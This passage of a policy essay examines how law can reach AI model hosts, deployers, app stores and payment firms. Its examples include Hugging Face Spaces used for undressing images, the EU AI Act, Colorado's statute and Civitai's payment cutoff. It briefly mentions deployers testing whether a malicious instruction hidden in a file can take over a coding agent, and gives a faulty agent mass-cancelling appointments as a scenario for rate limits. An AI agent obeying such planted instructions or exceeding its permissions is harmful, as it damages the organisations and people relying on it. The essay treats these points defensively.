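To measure demand, the team published its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and always returned an error message. In a week, the Spaces collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model sorted them, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. About 73% of the submissions were sexual. Of these, 83% sought to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor.

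Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they never advertised their Spaces for adult use, but it may not be one. People whom the mainstream products have refused probably look for little-known editors, so a new Space may attract more of them than an established one does. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. The code review counted only safeguards that a Space's author had written, so it could have missed refusals built into a model, although the test of nine editors suggests that such refusals are uncommon.

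Hugging Face's policy already forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. But the platform left enforcement inside each Space to the person who built it, and hardly any of these builders enforced the policy.

### The platform's reply

Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's questions about its moderation when the magazine reported the audit on July 28. Some pages that promoted undressing services disappeared after the magazine got in touch. The company later acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was not technically able to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Senator Maggie Hassan cited both statements two days later in a letter that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. She asked for details of any attempts at filtering, and whether the host,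 the Space's operator, the model's developer or some other firm is responsible for preventing misuse of a Space.

Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, told WIRED that the company "can easily filter" what goes in and out. The two positions are partly compatible. A Space can contain almost any program, so a single filter for games, translators, voice tools and picture editors would be very hard to build. But the audit concerned only some of the 1.5 million Spaces. A host could require a standard filter just for image editors, or just for the most popular ones, and refuse to run those that lacked it.

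On August 5 the researchers added a more practical answer to their project page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). They had built a prototype that tests from outside whether a Space can produce such images, and it automatically identified Spaces on Hugging Face that could. A host could use such a test without reading anyone's code or watching its users. The approach suits undressing tools because one harmless test picture is enough to reveal what they can do, which is not true of most dangerous abilities.

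France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police service Pharos and the regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining them and pointed to the Digital Services Act and to provisions of the AI Act that were about to take effect (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

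### What the law asks of a host

The EU's Digital Services Act contains the main European rules for firms that store material for their users. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it finds out. Article 16 requires every host to provide a way to report such content. A report counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to see that the content is illegal without detailed legal study. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store. To make hosts search every model for danger, European legislators would have to change that article or find a way around it.

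These rules fit images better than models. The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, in itself or through a related activity. A stored photograph of child abuse clearly qualifies. But an image-editing model that can make clothed people appear naked, and can also restore old family photographs, may not itself break any law, so a complaint about it may not oblige the host to act.

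Spaces are a harder case for the host. Article 6 protects hosts when they store information that users supply, and the Court of Justice has denied similar protection to platforms that play an active part in handling the content. When a Space generates a new image on the platform's own computers, the host is arguably doing more than storing information. It is unclear how a court would rule.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that the EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for removing intimate deepfakes. Rules in the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours, but removing an image does nothing about the model that made it. The Act's strongest duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, while Shultz and colleagues find most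 of the harm on small sites, often offshore. They want model hosts and other firms to have a duty of due diligence, backed by liability for failing to prevent abuse.

The AI Act adds few duties for model hosts. It regulates those who develop, deploy, import or distribute AI, and it leaves the liability rules of the Digital Services Act unchanged. A *distributor* is someone in the supply chain who makes an AI system available on the European market. A Space might count as a system, but a file of weights is only a model. The distributor's duties also mainly concern the paperwork of high-risk systems. Even the Act's ban on undressing systems, in force since December 2, 2026, applies mainly to the firms that build and operate them. Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024 that neither platform law nor AI law adequately covered model marketplaces, and for stored models that is still largely true.

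Britain has tried a different approach, outlawing the tool itself. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers a LoRA add-on that its maker trained for this purpose, but not a general image editor merely because someone could misuse it.

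Criminal law can also make it hard for hosts to check models. To test whether a model produces child abuse images, a host would have to generate one, which is itself a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI companies and child-protection groups, test models for this without breaking the law.

The British approach is also relevant to other harms. Notice-and-removal rules are weak for models mainly because most dangerous models are legal. If a legislature banned a defined class of models, such as those that had failed an official test for biological weapons, a European host that received a precise report of one would have to take it down, without any new law about hosts. The government would have to do the hard work of defining the class, as supporters of developer duties want.

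### Kimi K3 and the American hosting rules that never came

American officials considered regulating hosts directly. They had no power over Moonshot and the other Chinese developers that worried them, but many of the companies that would host the models are American.

In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have required American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for any breach, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Other officials discussed adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, publishing a warning about their models, or using powers over domestic supply chains. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these plans.

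The executive order would probably have worked as a ban. No company can guarantee that a very large model has no hidden flaw, and few would accept open-ended liability for a product they give away or sell cheaply. The order would also have needed to define "host". A cloud company that runs Kimi K3 for paying customers could plausibly insure against a breach, but the operator of a site that only stores the weights doesn't know who runs them or how well those users protect their systems.

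Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 revived these ideas. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought it nearly certain that some Chinese companies would go on the list.

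There were good reasons to hesitate. Uren notes that Chinese open-weight models are cheaper than the American alternatives, that companies can run them on their own hardware, and that they have proved useful against cyberattacks, as Hugging Face found after its own break-in. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that on July 23 the American and British testing institutes judged Kimi K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other leading models. Just Security reports that an industry letter of July 27 urged the authorities to let American developers keep using open models that the rest of the world can already download, with safeguards proportionate to the risk.

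Diplomatic concerns also weighed against restrictions. In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

In early August the White House settled its framework for voluntary review of new models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the unpublished text states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Axios described policy on Chinese open models as "far from resolved".

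*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October there was still no Entity List action and no general ban on commercial use. Congress had turned to government purchasing. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would keep models from ten named Chinese companies out of the Defense Department.

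The Senate text also covers *derivative models*, which are made from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Enforcing this would depend heavily on hosts labeling models' origins and on tracing which models they were derived from. Comparing weights could expose most fine-tuned or compressed copies, but it would not help detect distillation, the practice that angered Kratsios. For that, officials would have to rely on what the developer admitted or what investigators found.

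In a joint report of November 20, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and a partner committee found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. One group of the report's recommendations is titled "Know What Is Running". A host's records can supply only part of that information, because a company can download a model once and run it on its own machines for years. That company, the deployer, is often the only party that knows the model is in use.

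## The case for deployers

Supporters of regulating deployers argue that harm depends mostly on how a model is used, so the law should bind the organisation that chooses the use. A downloaded model has no effect on anyone until somebody connects it to data, software and people, and whoever does that knows what purpose it will serve.

Regulating deployers is attractive as a fallback because regulators wouldn't have to find the developer. An employer that uses an AI model to reject job applicants has a name and an address, and the applicants it rejects have reason to complain, whether the model came from Google or from an anonymous account.

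### Why harm might depend on use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, just as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

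Disinformation works similarly. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences, like email scanners, belong where attackers use a model's output. They would also require anyone who runs a model for others to monitor and report misuse. They expect monitoring to be easier than training a model to refuse, because an analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account, while a model has to accept or refuse each request as it arrives.

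They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also listed non-consensual intimate images at first, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person in a picture has consented.

Engineers in older fields already assess safety for a particular use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. By contrast, work on the most advanced AI models usually looks at dangers that don't depend on any one application, such as a model's ability to explain how to make a bomb.

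Buytaert would spread duties along the whole chain. He once wanted a Food and Drug Administration for software, but now prefers the way cars are regulated, because the agency approves drugs for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and a bar can lose its licence. *Responsibility follows control* would make deployers responsible for permissions and deployment, developers for testing and release, and hosts for the origin and integrity of files.

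The slogan "regulate conduct, not code" comes from a July 2026 article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, by the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras. He argues against banning Chinese open-weight models, partly because a ban would be hard to apply to an American start-up's improved version or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Prosecutors can pursue fraud or the theft of trade secrets whichever model is involved. Schnapper-Casteras is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI and so has a stake in how it is regulated. His argument supports punishing bad conduct afterwards, but one could consistently favour that and still oppose requiring every deployer to take precautions.

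The argument from use is convincing when the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on its setting, but much less so when the capability itself is dangerous. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply by Cullen O'Keefe, objects to blanket statements on either side because some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product.

Biological weapons are the hardest case. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the relevant information was already on the internet, and that the difficult steps were obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. Whether a model helps with those steps has to be tested, and models have become far more capable since 2024. Buytaert wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model making mass-casualty harm much easier, but he thought it was only a matter of time. He would let a government block a release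 if the model made such harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. That rule would apply to developers, so even a firm supporter of open weights doesn't rely on deployers to prevent the worst cases.

### One model in two products

Suppose a hospital and a software company download the same open-weight model. The hospital builds an agent that books, moves and cancels appointments, and the software company builds one that writes and runs code. Buytaert lists the controls that builders of such products can set, and the table gives illustrative settings for five of them.

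| Control | Hospital booking agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Sees free slots and the patient's own bookings, but no medical notes | Edits a copy of one project, with no passwords for live systems |
| Human approval | A nurse reads any message that mentions urgent symptoms | An engineer approves any command that deletes data or changes the live product |
| Logging | Each request, booking and cancellation | Each command, changed file and outside connection |
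| Rate limits | At most 20 cancellations an hour | A cap on commands, spending and network traffic |
| Reversal | Cancelled slots stay reserved for two hours | Backups sit where the agent can't reach them |

The rate limit shows why the deployer is well placed to choose these settings. If the hospital has 4,000 future appointments and a faulty agent cancels one every second, the calendar is empty after 67 minutes. With the limit, the hospital loses 20 appointments in the first hour and can restore all of them. The model's developer, the host and the compute provider couldn't have set that limit, because they don't know how many cancellations are normal at this hospital.

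The appropriate legal duties differ as well, so a single set of rules for the model would fit neither product well. The hospital should tell patients that they are dealing with AI, offer them a person instead, and check that patients who write poor English don't get later appointments. The software company should test whether a malicious instruction hidden in a file can take over the agent, keep the agent off other companies' computers, and report any case where it gets onto one.

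### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's main duties for deployers apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system has to:

- follow the instructions for use, and give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it;
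- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if there is reason to think it presents a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately, and keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- inform workers before using the system in their workplace, and inform people when the system helps make decisions about them.

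Under the Act, a deployer must report a serious incident first to the system's provider (its developer or seller). If the deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's duty to report to the authorities passes to the deployer. The Act therefore already has a small fallback rule for a missing developer.

Article 25 goes further and treats some deployers as providers. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this happens when a deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The deployer then takes on the heavier duties of a provider, such as managing risks, writing technical documentation and showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider has to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into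 a high-risk one.

An agent that books routine appointments is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. But if a hospital bought one from a vendor and then let it decide which emergency patients doctors see first, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system. A hospital that built the agent itself would already be the provider, because the Act's definition includes anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name. In both cases, the hospital would be responsible for the finished system even if no one could trace the model's developer, though it may struggle to document a model it knows little about.

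The coding agent would normally fall outside the high-risk categories, even if it could delete all of a customer's records. The categories mostly cover decisions about people and the safety of physical products, and an agent that acts on other software fits neither.

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave companies up to 16 more months (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock*, 2026). The duties in Article 26 now begin on December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and on August 2, 2028 for Annex I products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, they will match today's best closed models well before either date.

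Some duties did start on time. A requirement to tell people when they are talking to an AI system took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This requirement covers the hospital's booking agent.

### The ban on nudification apps

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids selling such a system, putting it into service or using it.

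According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban that negotiators agreed on in May targets systems made for nudification, systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it, and deployers.

The ban depends on consent, which a model can't check, but a website operator can ask for proof of consent or refuse all such requests. An operator who connects an ordinary image editor to an undressing site breaks the law no matter who trained the editor, so the authorities don't have to trace the model to its maker. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to prohibited uses, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

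Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Article 99 of the Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two. An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense.

The Act also exempts people from the duties of deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who uses AI on a home computer to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image therefore appears to be outside the ban, although national criminal law may apply.

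### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, which required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, xAI challenged it in federal court, and the attorney general decided not to enforce it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026.

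The statute replacing the Colorado AI Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on November 20.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about a person's education, job, housing, finance, insurance, health care or public services. To meet that standard, the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. A deployer must give notice before using such a tool. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played.

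The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision and access to the main evidence, and must not simply defer to the tool. But the deployer only has to provide this review "to the extent commercially reasonable". It must also keep records for three years.

Almost none of these duties would apply to the two agents in the example. The statute excludes routine scheduling and exempts hospitals covered by federal health-privacy law from most of its requirements. Those hospitals must still tell patients in general terms that they use advanced technologies. The coding agent makes no decisions about individuals. If the hospital used the same model to rank applicants for nursing jobs, the duties would apply, because the exemption doesn't cover employment.

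A hospital that ranks applicants with an open-weight model is responsible for notice, explanation and review even if nobody knows who trained the model. But when an applicant asks for details such as the tool's version, its developer and the data behind it, the hospital has to provide only what the developer has supplied, so the applicant may learn very little if the developer is anonymous.

### Enforcement so far

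Neither law's main duties have taken effect, so nobody knows yet how well deployers will comply. Colorado's preparations suggest that enforcement there will be light. The attorney general alone can enforce the new law, and must normally give an offender 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee in a state with many thousands of employers, landlords and lenders.

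Business and privacy groups have both criticized the law. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC objects that the law exempts many likely users of automated decision-making tools and gives individuals no right to sue.

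Better evidence should be available from January 2028, when the attorney general must begin reporting annually how many cases the office has brought and how many offenders failed to fix their violations in time. The reports will list developers and deployers separately.

Minnesota bans nudification technology, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds in July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court declined to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, and the free-speech question remains open.

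### People who are their own deployers

The most serious objection is that the deployer may be malicious. Someone who wants to break into the hospital's computers can download the same open-weight model, give it every permission and approve its actions. The attacker then has all five controls in the table, and is unlikely to keep six months of logs for the authorities.

As the objection shows, deployers differ from the other intermediaries because they can be the wrongdoers themselves. A deployer can act as a gatekeeper only against wrongdoing by its users.

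One response is to protect the targets of attacks. Email scanners block phishing messages no matter who wrote them, and a hospital that limits what each account can do also limits what an intruder can do with a stolen one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society.

Another reply is that many wrongdoers prefer a ready-made service to running a model themselves. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that firms selling access to models may be able to prevent misuse most cheaply, because they see new accounts, payments, patterns of requests and attempts to hide a user's location. His example is Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had taken more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

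That is about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. A large company can compare many accounts, which would make the pattern much clearer. But in this case, millions of exchanges still got through before a well-equipped firm stopped them. A small service built on an open-weight model would probably do worse, and a person who runs the model at home has no service provider to notice anything.

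The objection therefore holds for deployer duties meant to stop determined attackers, but it is weak against duties meant to prevent accidents, unfair decisions and careless use, because most of the organisations that cause these problems have customers and a reputation to lose.

### Small deployers and models they did not build

Honest deployers may be unable to do what the law requires. A dental practice with six staff can't examine Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters for hidden flaws. Even a large employer would struggle to prove that a hiring model is fair. Curl and Rozenshtein report at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict.

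Colorado has no exemption based on size. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, exempt businesses that fall below all three of these thresholds: about $28 million in annual revenue, personal data on 100,000 consumers or households, and half of revenue from selling or sharing such data. Exempting a small dental practice spares it the work of complying, but also leaves its job applicants unprotected by the rules.

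Deployers should mainly test their own products. For example, a dental practice that uses an AI agent can set up two fake patients and check whether one can get the other's bookings through the agent. This test takes an afternoon and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

The practice needs the model's supplier to help with the rest. Colorado requires developers to describe a tool's intended uses, known limitations and training data, to explain how to monitor it, and to announce important changes. But these requirements cover only tools that the developer has marketed, configured or licensed for the decisions in question. A practice that downloads a general-purpose model from an unknown account gets only the documentation the uploader chose to write.

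The practice could instead buy the agent from a vendor and use the contract to get protections the law doesn't provide. The vendor would promise to test the model, announce changes and pay for losses if it broke those promises. This moves the technical work to a firm with engineers and gives regulators someone to question when they can't reach the developer.

Colorado voids contract clauses that make one party pay for the other's own unlawful discrimination, so a vendor can't sell a biased hiring tool and leave the employer with all the liability. If the vendor supplied the required documents, the rule doesn't protect an employer that uses the tool for something the vendor didn't intend.

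In a discrimination case, a Colorado court divides fault between developer and deployer. If a rejected job applicant is owed $100,000 and the court finds the employer, as deployer, 60% at fault and the developer 40%, the employer owes $60,000 and the developer $40,000. If nobody can find the developer, the applicant may never receive the $40,000, unless existing law makes the employer pay the full amount.

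A legislature designing a fallback regime could make deployers pay the share of damages owed by any developer they can't identify. Deployers would then have a reason to choose models with a traceable developer, and unknown developers would have a reason to identify themselves. However, some harmless models from obscure developers would lose users. The rule would also be harder to apply to deliberate misuse, where, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, nobody has a good understanding of how to divide liability.

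Insurance could make such liability bearable for small firms, and Colorado's law leaves them free to buy it. If one dental practice in 500 faces a $200,000 claim each year, the expected cost is $400 per practice, and an insurer could cover each practice for somewhat more. An insurer with a thousand such customers could also pay for a thorough test of a popular model, which no practice could afford alone. It could charge less to practices that keep logs and require human approval.

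This works only if the claims are largely independent. If all thousand practices use the same model and it has a hidden flaw, they could all claim in the same year. The insurer would owe $200 million after collecting a little over $400,000 in premiums. It would probably cap its cover or exclude such failures, and the practices would bear the losses they were least able to foresee.

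## The case for app stores, payment firms and other channels

The owner of an undressing site can register it under a false name and run it from abroad, so regulators may never be able to enforce a duty on deployers against that person. But the site still needs customers and a way to take their money, so regulators who cannot trace the developer or the deployer can still write to Apple, Google, Visa and Mastercard.

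Sellers are numerous and easily replaced, but they get their customers and money through a few firms. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 services that undress people in photographs and over 1,700 sellers of made-to-order deepfakes. Most phone users outside China get their apps from Apple or Google, and most online shoppers pay through a few card networks. When one of these firms changes a rule, the change applies to every current seller at once and to any who start later.

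A channel can also judge a product by what it does, without knowing which model it uses. In November 2026, Apple removed the chatbot app Talkie worldwide after ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigated its AI characters in relation to children, according to *Apple entfernt den KI-Chatbot Talkie weltweit aus dem App Store* (Seyfferth, 2026).

### What each channel can do, and who can order it

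Apple and Google review apps before listing them and can withdraw them later. Withdrawal stops new installations, but an app already on a phone usually keeps working. A store can act quickly. Mel (2026) reports in *Telegram kurzzeitig aus dem App Store verbannt* that Apple removed the messaging app Telegram for 40 minutes in August 2026 over child sexual abuse material.

In the United States, app stores mostly act under their own rules. Officials can threaten to sue them under consumer-protection law or, in California, under a 2025 statute aimed at firms that knowingly help deepfake pornography services operate. In the EU, anyone can send a store a notice of illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, but the store decides how to respond.

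European product-safety officials have a stronger power under the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, which also applies to AI systems. If they have no other effective way to end a serious risk, they can order an operator to take content off a website or app. They can order internet companies to restrict access only if the operator doesn't comply, which makes this a small fallback regime.

To accept cards, a seller needs an account with a payment processor, which has to follow the card networks' rules. The processor can drop the seller under its contract without going to court. Governments can forbid payments to named people and companies through sanctions, but otherwise they mostly ask payment firms to act voluntarily. In 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay about sellers of sexual deepfake tools. According to *How to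 Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the attorneys general wanted the firms to refuse known sellers and to look for others themselves.

Search companies can remove a site from their results or rank it lower. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* found that Google consistently listed deepfake tools at the top. European data protection law lets people have some results removed from searches for their own names, but this right doesn't apply to a search for "undress app". The Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk also cover the largest search engines, but the companies can largely choose how to reduce that risk.

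Advertising networks can refuse a seller's advertisements, usually under their own policies, but sellers have other ways to promote themselves. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six Reddit forums about sexual AI images and found that 1,543 of their 17,386 users had mentioned a commercial undressing app. Most of the ten busiest promoters shared referral links to more than one app, and advertising networks have no control over such posts.

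Seizing a web address involves the most legal process. American prosecutors can ask a judge for a warrant to seize an address used for certain crimes, such as distributing child sexual abuse material. They can do this for any address ending in .com, even if the owner lives abroad, because an American company runs the .com registry. The owner can reopen at a new address, but loses the old one's visitors and search ranking.

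No published study seems to have measured how much delisting, advertising bans or seized addresses reduce the use of AI services. Three episodes involving stores and payment firms come closer to a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event changes one thing and researchers can compare outcomes before and after.

### Civitai and its card processor

Civitai sells memberships and an on-site currency called Buzz, which users spend to generate images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. In spring 2025 it banned some adult content to satisfy its payment processor, but the processor dropped it anyway, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users to buy Buzz while they could and promised cryptocurrency and bank payments within a week, but the processor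 cut it off a day early.

On May 22 Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, including images suitable for children. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The processor thus helped change the platform's rules within days, although 404 Media reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

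The best measurements come from *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), which searched eight sites for image models whose descriptions advertised a use the sites prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947. Many such models moved when Civitai tightened its rules on April 23, 2025. Of the models created that month, 62% were on CivArchive, a site that indexes models stored elsewhere, and 79% of those had appeared there on April 24.

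On Civitai itself, the number of new models of this kind barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence that payment pressure failed. Wang and colleagues don't say what prompted the April rules, and 404 Media reports that Civitai made its changes for the payment processor in May. Models that Civitai deleted before the researchers searched would probably be missing from both counts. The ban on real people also came too late in May to affect that month's figure much, and only 935 of the 23,947 models imitate real people.

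Many models remained available after Civitai removed them. Wang and colleagues found 997 that people could still reach through CivArchive. According to 404 Media, the 5,000 models of real people reappeared on Hugging Face because users organised an archiving effort on Discord. Civitai had given uploaders a short period to retrieve their files, which also gave others time to copy them.

Still, a user who could once make a picture on Civitai in a few clicks now has to find the file and somewhere to run it. Some people will give up, but nobody appears to have measured how many, or whether people made fewer deepfakes afterwards.

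Card networks also serve many competing sites, so users who switch sites may face the same rules. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025).

### Undressing apps in the Apple and Google stores

Apple's and Google's app stores both ban undressing apps. Researchers at the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched the stores for words such as "nudify" and tested the apps they found on AI-generated pictures of women. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reports that by January 21, 2026 they had found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 38 in both. The group counted 31 removals by Google and 27 by Apple (Apple said 28), a little over half of the apps found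 in each store. Apple later restored two, according to The Verge's *Nudify apps ttp report google apple app stores*.

In April the group found that the stores' own search suggestions and advertisements sometimes led users to undressing apps (Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026)). Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*, which adds that 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors.

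In July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight apps from its store and that Google remove five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Apple removed several (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026). In October Apple explicitly banned apps that hide undressing features inside ordinary photo editors. Weeks later WIRED reported a network of more than 400 apps that could make deepfakes, according to Sherman, a campaigner against such apps (*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, 2026).

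These figures don't show whether the problem grew or shrank, because the investigators used different searches and definitions. To find out, someone would have to repeat one test with the same search terms every month. A study by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown could serve as a baseline. They tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make nude deepfakes, while 16 more refused only some attempts (Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*). None of the audits measured whether users of a removed app stopped or installed another.

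Reviewers could have found many of these apps, since the Tech Transparency Project used only free features and plainly worded requests. The stores have a reason to be lenient, because they take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps. The apps in the January audit had earned $117 million in total, so the stores' share was at most about $35 million. Sherman cites a later figure of $3.9 billion for the two companies, but it includes Grok, a general chatbot that many people pay for with other uses in mind.

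The January apps had about 705 million downloads and averaged 17 cents of revenue per download. Most users probably paid nothing, so card firms could not have stopped those users. One app, Collart, offered four free videos a day to users who watched advertisements. A regulator would need help from advertising networks as well as payment firms to cut off its income.

### Berlin's notice about DeepSeek

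In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek, which has no office in the EU, ignored the request, so Kamp turned to the app stores, according to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*.

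On June 27 Kamp reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. Kamp's office argued that DeepSeek had broken Article 46 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires safeguards for data sent abroad, because it had not shown that Germans' data was protected in China to a standard equivalent to the EU's (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

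Both stores refused to block the app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. Kamp planned to use the stores' complaints procedure and then, if necessary, an out-of-court settlement body. The app stayed available after the notice, so no one could measure the effect of removing it.

A store, like a model host, has to act on a notice only if the illegality is plain. A one-minute test may be enough to identify an undressing app, but the legality of data transfers to China depends on Chinese surveillance law and DeepSeek's contracts. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether stores should become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of such disputes, and notes that an app could count as illegal in one country and legal in another. If a court or regulator had issued a binding order, the stores would not have had to judge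 the legality themselves.

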